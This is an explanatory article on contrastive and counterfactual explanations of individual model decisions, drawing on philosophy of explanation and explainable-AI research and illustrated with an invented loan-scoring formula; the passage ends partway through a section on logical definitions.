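# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of individual model decisions

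## What are contrastive and counterfactual explanations of a model's decision?

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are two related ways to explain a single decision by a computer model, such as refusing a loan or classifying a web page as unsafe. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have been different if certain facts about the case had been different. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with a higher income. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced one output rather than another. Philosophers had worked on both ideas for decades, as accounts of causes and explanations in general, before computer scientists developed ways for programs to produce such explanations. Interest grew because many models are too complicated for anyone to follow how they work internally, while people who are turned down still want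 to know why.

### The loan model

A model here means a trained function, which turns an input into an output in a way that a computer has worked out from past examples. The input is a list of features, each a measured property of the case, such as an income, an age, or the number of times a word occurs on a page. Most models that sort cases into classes compute a score from the features and then compare it with a threshold, a fixed number that separates one verdict from the other.

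Take an invented lender whose model uses three features:

score = income + 4 × (years in job) − 2 × debt

Money is in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves any application that scores at least 40. An applicant has an income of 40, has spent 2 years in her job and owes 10. Her score is 40 + 8 − 20 = 28, so the lender refuses her.

The inputs that score exactly 40 make up the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. With three features, the boundary is a flat plane in three-dimensional space. The applicant's score is 12 points too low. If her income had been 52 and nothing else had changed, she would have scored 40 and the lender would have approved her. The changed input (52, 2, 10) is therefore a valid counterfactual, meaning one for which the model gives the desired output. With an income of 51, she would have scored 39 and been rejected. Changing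 either of the other features alone, to five years in the job or a debt of 4, would also have raised her score to 40.

The formula explains the whole model, and anyone who has it can work out the decision for every possible applicant. The statement about 52 explains at most one decision. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, call an explanation of the whole model "global" and an explanation of one case "instance-level", which other writers call "local". The figure of 52 does not apply even to similar applicants. Someone with the same income and the same 2 years in a job, but a debt of 20, would need an income of 72.

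Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a toy model to show the difference between explaining an outcome across the whole model and explaining a single decision. The model picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on every hot day and on no other day, so heat distinguishes the beach from all other outings across the whole model. It picks the mountain for a climber on mild days and for a skier on freezing ones, and these cases share neither a temperature nor an activity. The choice of the mountain for one climber on one mild day can still be explained, because a change in the temperature alone, or in the activity alone, would have changed the outing. Approval in the loan model resembles the mountain, since a large enough income outweighs any debt and approved applicants therefore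 need not share any single value. Amgoud and Cooper note that the vast majority of existing research deals with single decisions.

With three features, the lender could explain its decisions by publishing its formula. But Martens and Provost worked with documents, where every word in the vocabulary is a feature and a model may have a million of them. Nobody could tell from a list of weights that long why the model blocked a particular page.

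### The counterfactual form

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave what is now the usual definition, in two sentences. The first is "Score p was returned because variables V had values (v₁, v₂, …)". The second says that if V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), the model would have returned a different score, p′. The applicant would be told that her score was 28 because her income, years in the job and debt were 40, 2 and 10, and that it would have been 40 if they had been 52, 2 and 10. In the paper's own example, a bank tells someone that it denied them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered them one if their income had been £45,000.

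Many such pairs of sentences are true of any one decision. On this account, the ideal pair describes the smallest possible change to the input values, so somebody has to choose a distance function, a rule for measuring how far a changed input lies from the original.

The definition comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows that p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues changed the condition to depend on another fact, q, so that S would not believe p if q were false. They argue that q then explains S's belief, because S holds the belief only while q is true. In the lending example, S is the lender's model, the belief is the verdict "refuse", and q is "her income is below 52".

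None of this requires looking inside the model. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts, not the algorithm's internal state or logic. Anyone who could submit altered applications to the lender and see the decisions could find the figure of 52 by trial and error, without learning that the model multiplies years by 4 and debt by 2. An explanation made from inputs and outputs alone is a black-box explanation. For Wachter and colleagues, this was the main attraction. Even a very small neural network they used, with two hidden layers of 20 units, had 941 adjustable weights, and they doubted that a layperson could use an explanation of its workings. They hoped that counterfactuals would still help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

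The main alternative at the time was to fit a simple model to the complicated one around a single case and present the simple model as the explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but wrong at very large and very small scales, and misleading to anyone who does not know where it breaks down. A valid counterfactual avoids this problem because the model does approve at 52, but it covers only that one altered case.

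One can check the definition's second sentence by running the model on the changed input, but no run of the model can check the "because" in the first.

### The contrastive form

A contrastive explanation starts from two possible outputs, the one that occurred (the fact) and an alternative that did not (the foil). If someone asks why a lender refused her rather than approving her, the refusal is the fact and the approval is the foil. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) did much to bring them into computer science. Miller concluded from work in philosophy and psychology that people who ask "why?" generally have a foil in mind, even when they don't state it.

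The survey's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small creatures. A spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. A beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings. A fly has six legs, five eyes and two wings, while a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", a good answer is that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs can't explain why the program labeled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", since both have six, so the answer has to mention the stinger or the extra wings. Legs are a good answer again if the question is why it labeled that same picture "bee" rather than "spider".

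In the loan example, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are nearly the same. The model can only approve or refuse, so approval is the only foil for refusal. Any change to the input that turns refusal into approval therefore also identifies a difference relevant to why the model refused the loan rather than approving it. For example, the applicant's income was 40, and 52 would have been enough.

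In other cases the two differ. Miller's survey points out that, in talk about causes, a counterfactual is a case in which the *cause* is absent, whereas a foil is an alternative *outcome*, so either can be given with little reference to the other. For example, raising the applicant's income from 40 to 41 raises her score from 28 to 29. That is a true counterfactual about the score, and it fits the 2017 definition, but it is little help to someone asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Conversely, "eight legs rather than six" is a fair answer about the spider and the beetle, although changing only the legs gives a creature with six legs, eight eyes and no wings, which matches nothing in the table, so we can't tell how the program would classify it. A contrastive answer may cite just one of several differences, while a counterfactual has to change enough of them to produce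 the other output.

Some contrastive questions compare two outcomes that both happened. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "why P here but Q there?", where both did. The applicant might ask why the lender refused her but approved her colleague, which compares two actual inputs.

Technical papers use the two terms more loosely. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) defines the contrastive explanations of an input x as all plausible inputs x′ for which h(x′) ≠ h(x), where h is the model. Other authors call these inputs counterfactual explanations, and Karimi and colleagues accept that name too. Karimi and colleagues also recast the applicant's question, "why was I rejected?", as a question about what profile would have led to the loan. A computer can answer the second question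 far more easily, but it is not obviously the same question. Statisticians who estimate the effects of causes also use the word "counterfactual". *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) says the core idea is the same in both fields, but its use and interpretation differ.

### From MYCIN to credit scoring

Programs were answering "why not?" questions by the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on infections, reasoned with hand-written if-then rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a user asking why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program searched for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found one. It then checked its record of the session and found that the rule had not applied because it required a coccus, a round bacterium, and this organism was a rod. Miller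 cites MYCIN's "Why didn't you do X?" questions as an early case of users supplying a foil.

MYCIN's answer named the clause that had actually blocked the rule, which was possible because the program could translate its rules into English. This explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the rule currently in use. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a system. MYCIN's builders were still not satisfied. They recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the program contained no information about why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so it could cite the rule but not explain why it held.

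Trained models have no such rules to print. Martens and Provost, writing in the early 2010s, wanted to tell advertisers and managers why a classifier had flagged a web page as objectionable. They defined an explanation as a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the classification and removing only some of them does not. For one page that the model classed as adult, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because such sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age. Martens and Provost mostly left aside the question of why a page had *not* been flagged, because the usual answer is that it lacked every one of the countless combinations of words that would have been enough. The refused applicant is asking this kind of question, since she lacks every combination of income, job and debt that would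 have got her the loan.

Wachter and colleagues objected that this work allowed only one kind of change, the removal of words from documents. Their own definition allows any feature to change to any new value. Karimi and colleagues' table lists four methods from before Wachter and colleagues' and more than fifty from after it, all by the end of 2020.

Part of the appeal of counterfactuals was legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people certain rights over automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues saw counterfactuals as a way to inform people without exposing trade secrets. European law has since moved some way towards them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held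 that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. It added that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result.

### A true statement and an explanation

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe counterfactual explanations as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them, but doubt that these explanations give much help to someone who wants to show that a decision was faulty.

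A more basic objection is that these statements may explain very little. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both the changed input and a causal equation that supports the claim about what would have happened. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, takes up a similar objection from an earlier review, that the counterfactual approach does not clearly provide causal understanding.

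The loan example shows why one might worry, because lenders with different rules can give the same true explanation. A second lender could approve everyone with an income of at least 52 and ignore jobs and debts. It would also refuse the applicant, and could truthfully tell her that an income of 52 would have changed the decision. Paying off 6 of the 10 she owes would have got her the loan at the first lender but made no difference at the second. She cannot tell from the explanation which of these rules her lender uses.

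A defender can reply that, at either lender, the applicant has still learned that in her own case income made the difference between refusal and approval, with everything else unchanged. Wachter and colleagues never claimed that she would learn the lender's formula. Whether the fact about her income explains the refusal depends partly on what she wanted to know when she asked why.

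## What does a "why" question about a model's output ask for?

The meaning of the applicant's question depends on the alternatives she had in mind. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel made this point in 1981 with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. In Garfinkel's version, retold in Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest meant to ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops. According to Futility Closet's *Willie Sutton* (2005), the real Sutton denied saying this and said he robbed banks because he loved it, which would have been a better answer to the priest's question. Miller reports Garfinkel's conclusion that we always explain a "state of affairs together with a definite space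 of alternatives to it".

### Topic, contrast class and relevance

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, from his book *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) built a general theory around the same idea. He called it pragmatic in the linguist's sense, because what a sentence expresses can depend on who says it and when. On his view, an explanation answers a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the proposition they want a reason for. The contrast class is the set of alternatives they are considering, including the topic. The relevance relation specifies what sort of reason they want. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

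An answer then has the form "this topic, in contrast to the other members of the class, because A". For van Fraassen, "because" signals only that A is the kind of reason requested, though many philosophers expected it to stand for something deep, such as a cause or a law of nature. In his example, he gets up at seven after the milkman's clatter wakes him. He got up because of the clatter if you want the events that led up to his rising, but he had no real motive and got up from habit.

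Every why-question also assumes that its topic is true, that the other members of its contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant proposition is true. Van Fraassen holds that the question arises only where accepted background knowledge implies the first two assumptions and does not rule out the third. Otherwise, the question should be rejected. For example, if the applicant asks what motive the model had for its decision, the lender can fairly reply that a formula has no motives, though she could still ask about the lender's motive for using it.

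### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen tells a story to show how much difference context can make. As a tower's shadow approaches the terrace of a French nobleman, the Chevalier, his guest asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. Given the sun's course and the laws of trigonometry, that height determines the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid gives a different account. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

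The same trigonometry can be used to calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow, but normally only the first calculation seems to explain anything. Philosophers had struggled to say why. Van Fraassen's answer is that people who ask why something is so normally want to know what led up to it. When they want to know its purpose instead, as in the housemaid's story, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

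The lender's formula can also be solved for income. A score of 28, two years in the job and a debt of 10 imply an income of 40, but nobody would say that the applicant earns 40 because she scored 28. Now suppose she learns the formula, pays off 6 of her debt and reapplies with a score of exactly 40. If a friend asks why she owes 4 and not some other sum, "because that brings my score to 40" is a good answer.

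A critic can reply that her earlier wish to reach 40 explains the repayment, and the score itself does not. Likewise, the Chevalier's vow came before his tower. This reply seems right, and it suggests that explanation follows the order of causes after all, while context determines which causes to mention.

### What the refused applicant might be asking

The topic of the applicant's question is that the lender refused her. If the contrast is approval, the answer is that she was 12 points short. But suppose the lender also refers applicants to a human officer if they score at least 30 but less than 40. If she asks why the model refused her rather than referring her, the answer is that she was 2 points short. An income of 42 or a debt of 9 would have been enough for a referral.

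She may instead be thinking of a colleague whom the lender approved. He earns 36, has spent 6 years in his job and owes 10, so he scores 36 + 24 − 20 = 40. "Your income was too low" doesn't explain the difference, since he earns less than she does. His four extra years in the job add 16 points, which more than makes up for the 4 he loses on income. In van Fraassen's theory, the alternatives in a contrast class must be false, so the class can't include the colleague's approval, which is true. It includes the lender refusing *him* instead. Miller also lists contrasts over time. If the lender approved her last year, the decision may have changed because she has borrowed more since then or because the lender has changed its model.

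The reasons so far have all been steps in the model's computation. If she wants to know what in the training data led to her refusal, the answer concerns other people. Perhaps past borrowers with large debts often failed to repay, so training gave debt a weight of −2. With a weight of −0.8, she would have scored 40. If she is asking about the lender's policy, the answer is that the lender chose a threshold of 40, perhaps to keep defaults low, and would have approved her with a threshold of 28. These answers are compatible, and a lender could give all of them.

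A program that writes refusal letters must choose a contrast and a kind of reason before it can write one. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warn in *Explainable AI* that the contrast may not be easy to elicit from the person asking.

### How good is an answer?

Van Fraassen proposed three ways to judge a relevant answer, though he was less confident in them than in the rest of his theory. One is to ask how likely the answer is to be true, given what people in that context already accept.

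Another test of an answer is how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. This requires setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability is already 1 and nothing could raise it. He admits that context also decides what else to set aside. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In his example, ten outcomes start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers the probability of the one that occurred to 0.090 but cuts the other nine to about 0.00001 each, so the one that occurred is now far more probable than any of the others.

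The last way to evaluate an answer is to compare it with its rivals, which may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make the answer irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected Janet if we don't know which department she applied to. Once we learn that she applied to history, the department "screens off" her sex, meaning that her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected.

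This comparison gives an odd result for the loan. Once we know that the applicant scored 28, her income makes no further difference to the probability of refusal. "Your score was 28" is therefore a better answer than "your income was 40", although she can do much less with it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, object more generally that van Fraassen's rule always prefers causes late in the chain. He has a partial defence, because only something that answers the question can displace another answer. If she is asking which facts on her form mattered, her score is not a candidate. But this defence depends on the relevance relation, rather than the comparison, to exclude the score.

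### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on the relevance relation. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's main example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that for any two true propositions there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

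It is easy to build such a case for the lender, with an answer that passes all of van Fraassen's tests but explains nothing. If the relevant facts are facts about the letters the lender sends, then "Because our letter to you begins 'We regret'" is an answer to "why did you refuse me?". The answer is true, and if the lender writes "We regret" only to people it has refused, it also favours refusal over approval as strongly as possible. The score is not a better answer, because once either the score or the letter's wording is known, the other does not change the probability of refusal.

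Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that the critics overlooked a restriction in van Fraassen's book: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context determines only which of the factors already in accepted science are relevant. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question too. Salmon wanted a firmer standard, an ideal text containing everything objectively relevant to an event. Lloyd and Anderson argue that people could consult such a text only through the science of the day, so it would make no difference to how they request, give or judge explanations.

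This handles the astrologer example, but the letter is a harder case because no science lists what is relevant to one lender's decisions. Kitcher and Salmon argue that if van Fraassen restricts relevance to avoid the conclusion that "anything goes", he has to accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies.

Harding and colleagues propose a different limit, that an explanation must cite something the outcome causally depends on. They return to an example van Fraassen borrowed, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this to show that relevance itself varies with context. Harding and colleagues interpret the four explanations as parts of a single causal story, which differ because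 the listeners have different decisions to make.

The equivalent for a model would be to admit only facts that its output depends on. This restriction is principled because we can apply it without knowing who is asking. It excludes the letter, since rewording it would not change the verdict, and the applicant's star sign for the same reason. The training data and the threshold are still admissible because changing them could have changed the verdict. Even a philosopher who distrusts talk of causes could accept the restriction, because anyone with access to the model can make a change and observe the result, although retraining it on different data may be expensive.

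The restriction still leaves too many candidates. The refusal depends on the applicant's income, job and debt, on three weights and a threshold, and on the computer having power. Harding and colleagues would choose among these by how useful each is to the person asking. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down in a drought and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. Thatch and drought both caused the fire, and he would learn as much from hearing about one as the other, but only the thatch helps him decide whether to replace his own roof. By the same reasoning, an applicant who cannot earn more but could pay off some debt should hear about the debt.

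Some questions fall outside the restriction. If the applicant is asking whether it was fair to count debt so heavily, no list of the factors the decision depends on will settle that. Kitcher and Salmon were right that context cannot make just anything relevant, but much still depends on it.

### Pragmatic accounts in explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make model outputs understandable, disagree about how far to follow van Fraassen. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) adopts his why-questions and leaves the relevance relation about as unrestricted as Kitcher and Salmon feared. The reasoning need not be logical or causal, and the account has no notion of truth. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) instead builds on Peter Achinstein's rival theory that to explain is to try to make someone understand by answering their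 questions, whether or not those questions are about causes.

The usual argument for a pragmatic account is that a correct answer is useless to someone who cannot grasp it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) defends that position but also identifies a danger in it. If the aim is only to get more oncologists to trust a program's diagnoses, a hypnotizing explanation would be enough. The paper therefore looks for a pragmatic standard that is not merely subjective.

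An answer can also suit the listener and still hide something. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that an explanation must resolve the puzzle that made the person ask, but that this is not enough. In its loan example, the applicant would have got the loan on her existing salary if she had been white. A letter that mentioned only her salary might be true and might be just what she had asked for, but the paper's further condition requires the bank to tell her that being white would have changed the decision.

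Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wants a pragmatic account but rejects van Fraassen's, which he thinks lacks any objectivity. He proposes shifting the focus from explanation to understanding. He argues that explanations have to be true, and that nobody can give a true explanation of why a deep neural network made a particular decision, even with access to its weights and training data. Understanding, in his view, has a less strict standard, as when a subway map distorts distances but still helps people understand the subway system. Páez therefore recommends simplified models that approximate the original and suit the people who will use them. Mittelstadt and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that people are asking for everyday explanations and that approximations of this kind are more like scientific models.

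Páez seems to ask too much of a true explanation. If relevance means dependence, then "because your income was 40, given the rest of your application" can be true of a network that nobody understands. His doubts about experimenting with inputs are harder to answer. He argues that someone who changes the inputs and watches the outputs gets only generalizations from a few cases, whereas real counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. The applicant knows even less if all she has is the figure of 52. Karimi and colleagues replaced her question, "why was I rejected?", with one about what would have led to the loan. Páez considers the answer to their question a hypothetical statement, not an explanation.

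## What counts as an answer to "why this rather than that"?

Even if an answer may cite only the factors that the refusal depends on, there are many of them, and an applicant who asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her does not want them all. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing which factors to cite, and the best known is Lipton's.

### Lipton's difference condition

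Lipton's (1990) difference condition is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ..." (quoted in Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012, *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*). P is the fact, Q is the foil, and the history of not-Q is whatever led to Q not happening.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones. Smith has paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis is the cause of his paresis (P). If Jones never had syphilis, that is the absence in the history of his not having paresis (not-Q), and the two facts together explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis but would no longer explain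 the contrast.

The word "corresponding" excludes irrelevant absences. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. If Monash invited him and Oxford did not, Monash's invitation explains his choice, because the corresponding event would have been an invitation from Oxford. The absence of an invitation from Cambridge is irrelevant. Lipton admits that he has no principled way to say which event corresponds to which, though in practice it is usually clear.

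The condition also explains why an answer changes with the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. It can't explain why India had a famine rather than some other country where the rains also failed. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that.

The condition works well on the loan model when there are two applicants. Suppose the lender approves a second applicant, who also has an income of 40 and 2 years in his job but owes only 4. He scores 40 + 8 − 8 = 40. They differ only in debt, and the extra 6 she owes lowers her score by 12 points, exactly the amount she lacked. "You owe 10 and he owes 4" is therefore the answer to why the lender refused her rather than him. Her income is not an answer, although an income of 52 would have got her the loan.

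Real cases usually differ in several ways. The applicant earns more than the approved colleague from the earlier example, but her higher income raised her score, so it did not cause the refusal and the condition rules it out. Comparing her with an approved applicant who has an income of 46, 2 years in the job and a debt of 7, and who also scores 40, is harder. Both income and debt count against her in this comparison, and matching him on only one of them would have left her at 34. Lipton includes the problem of multiple differences among the questions his account leaves open.

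Absences cause a different problem. Lavelle and colleagues give the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would cite her failure to do so. They argue that a contrastive account can tell the two absences apart, but only after a significant adjustment, because Lipton's wording requires something present in the history of the fact and missing from that of the foil. The adjustment is easy for the loan model because every application has a number in each of its three fields, so the "corresponding event" can be a different number in the same field. The applicant's four missing years can then be restated as the fact that she had 2 years and her colleague had 6.

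### Lewis's and Temple's alternatives

Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of it, so people who ask why need ways to indicate which part they want. One way is to say "rather than", which requests information about the actual history that would not also have applied to the history of the alternative, had that happened instead. For example, Lewis went to Monash partly because Monash invited him and partly because he had good friends there. He had good friends in Oxford too, so friendship would also have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Only the invitation explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

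Lipton objects that Lewis's test is too permissive. Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would then not explain why he chose Monash, but it would still pass the test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. One might revise the test to consider invitations in general rather than that particular letter. But if Lewis goes only where he is invited, some invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. The Monash invitation therefore fails the revised test even when only Monash invited him, which is the case where it does explain his choice.

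Lipton also thinks Lewis's proposal conflicts with Lewis's own theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, if the present had been different, the past would normally have been the same until a small "miracle" shortly beforehand. If Lewis had gone to Oxford instead of Monash, he would still have written the same letters and booked the same tickets for Monash, but somehow ended up in Oxford. It is hard to say which of his reasons would have caused that trip.

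Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, doubted that contrastive questions need a theory of their own, because he took "why P rather than Q?" to be equivalent to "why P and not Q?", a question about an ordinary proposition. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, sets out Lipton's two replies. First, a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Second, a contrast can be harder to explain. To explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we have to say that her essay was better than his, not just that it was good.

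Gijsbers accepts only the reply about the plays. Someone who hates all plays, but old ones most, can still cite that preference to explain why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*. The words "rather than" let him take for granted that he went to one of the two. Gijsbers thinks the essay example fails because "Kate wrote a good essay" does not explain why she won if Frank might also have written a good one.

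Gijsbers also thinks that Lipton treated two kinds of question as one. Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, so asking why Smith rather than Jones got it means asking why Smith got it and why Jones didn't, and one generalization about syphilis answers both. Temple's "and" is about right for questions of this sort, but wrong for *Jumpers* and *Candide*, because only one of the plays could be chosen that evening. Gijsbers adds that a good answer also contains a contrast, so its full form is "A rather than B, because C rather than D". For the applicant, that would be "refused rather than approved, because you owed 10 rather than 4".

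### One case or two?

Gijsbers's division is close to Miller's. Miller calls a question alternative if its foil is imagined, and congruent if it compares two actual cases. One of his examples is a program that labels a picture of a bird "crow". The beak, feathers, wings and feet all support that label, but they don't explain why the program labelled the picture "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white plumage. If there are two pictures, one labelled "crow" and the other "magpie", the question is congruent and the difference condition applies directly, because only one picture shows white feathers.

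What the condition requires is less clear when there is only one picture. Lipton recognized this difficulty. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even though there was no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. Similarly, a particle may swerve rather than travel straight because it passed through a field, even if no other particle missed the field. In such cases, he writes, the idea of a corresponding event "gets no purchase".

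A model's decision about one input is such a case. The classifier runs once on the picture and produces a score for each of its labels. The same pixels and internal steps lead to the high score for "crow" and the lower score for "magpie", so the fact and the absence of the foil share nearly all of their history.

Lipton suggested that comparisons between two people often stand in for a question about one of them. We really want to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had not had paresis. That question is too vague to answer, because there are many ways to avoid paresis. Using Jones as the foil makes it more definite, since we then hold fixed everything in Smith's past that matches Jones's. Lipton says the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy.

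With a model, the lender can resubmit the applicant's own form with a debt of 4 and see the verdict change. This supplies the second history that the alternative question lacked, and the fields on the form show which events in the two histories correspond. But the lender still has to choose which second run to use. A run with an income of 52 also ends in approval, and it makes income the difference rather than debt. The comparison with the second applicant left no such choice, because his income and his years in the job were the same as hers.

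### What can correspond inside a model?

Features make good corresponding events when each has a fixed meaning, as on a loan form. Pixels in a photograph do not, because the top left pixel may show a wing in one picture and sky in the next, and no single pixel stands for white plumage.

The model chose "crow" rather than "magpie" because the crow score was higher, much as Kate rather than Frank won the prize because her essay was better. Both explanations are true, but they naturally lead us to ask what made the score higher or the essay better.

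Dividing the gap between two scores among the features goes further, but the result depends on which case the applicant is compared with. Her income added 40 to her score, her job added 8 and her debt took away 20, so her debt seems to be the only thing that counted against her. These figures compare her with an imaginary person who has no income, no job and no debt. Compared with an approved applicant who has an income of 52, 2 years in the job and a debt of 10, her debt contributes nothing and her income accounts for all 12 points of the gap.

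That leaves the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from its input before it scores the classes. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, look for the contrast there. In the text classifiers they study, all classes share the same representation, h, and each has its own list of weights, w. The score for a class is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by the matching weight. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a new list

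u = w(fact) − w(foil)

and the model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when the sum of h weighted by u is positive.

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a bird classifier represents a picture with two numbers, one for how birdlike it is and one for how black the plumage is. The weights for "crow" are (5, 2) and those for "magpie" are (5, −2), so their difference, u, is (0, 4). If the picture's representation, h, is (3, 1), the scores are 17 for crow and 13 for magpie. Being birdlike adds 15 to both scores and so cancels, as Miller's example requires, and the plumage accounts for the whole difference of 4. Jacovi and colleagues do the same with hundreds of numbers by projecting h onto u, which removes every part of the representation that supports the two classes equally.

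The projection alone doesn't show which words or ideas in the text mattered, so the researchers remove something from the input or the representation and measure the change in the fact's share of the probability that the model gives to the fact and foil together. This change can range from −1 to 1. They can mask individual words, or they can erase a concept such as gender by removing every direction in the representation from which a linear classifier could detect it. As a check, they planted artificial marker words that distinguished the classes in the training data, and the method ranked these markers highest.

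They then tested a model that reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral. Such models are known to rely on shortcuts, such as predicting entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Erasing this overlap changed the model's preference for entailment over neutral by 0.433, but its preference for entailment over contradiction by only 0.006. The shortcut therefore helps to explain why the model predicts entailment rather than neutral, but hardly explains why it doesn't predict contradiction, a difference that an explanation without a foil would have hidden.

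Another model predicted people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The next largest effect was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". When Jacovi and colleagues masked only names and pronouns, the effect on the paralegal choice was about 0.105. The difference may mean that other words in a biography also indicate gender, or that erasing the concept removes more than gender.

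This is probably as close as a single run can get to the difference condition, but it replaces presence and absence with degrees of support. Legal vocabulary presumably favours both "attorney" and "paralegal", so the explanation depends on how much more it favours one of them. As Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge, the method erases only what a linear classifier can detect and examines only the last layer. The network may therefore have used a concept in an earlier layer even if erasing it changes nothing.

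### The contrast in logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, credit Lipton with part of the inspiration for their definitions, which they state for classifiers written as logical formulas. For a congruent question, the inputs are descriptions of two cases, S and S′, and two properties, φ and ψ, such as "refused" and "approved". The output is three formulas. θ is true of the first case, θ′ is true of the second, and χ is true of both. They must satisfy

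S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

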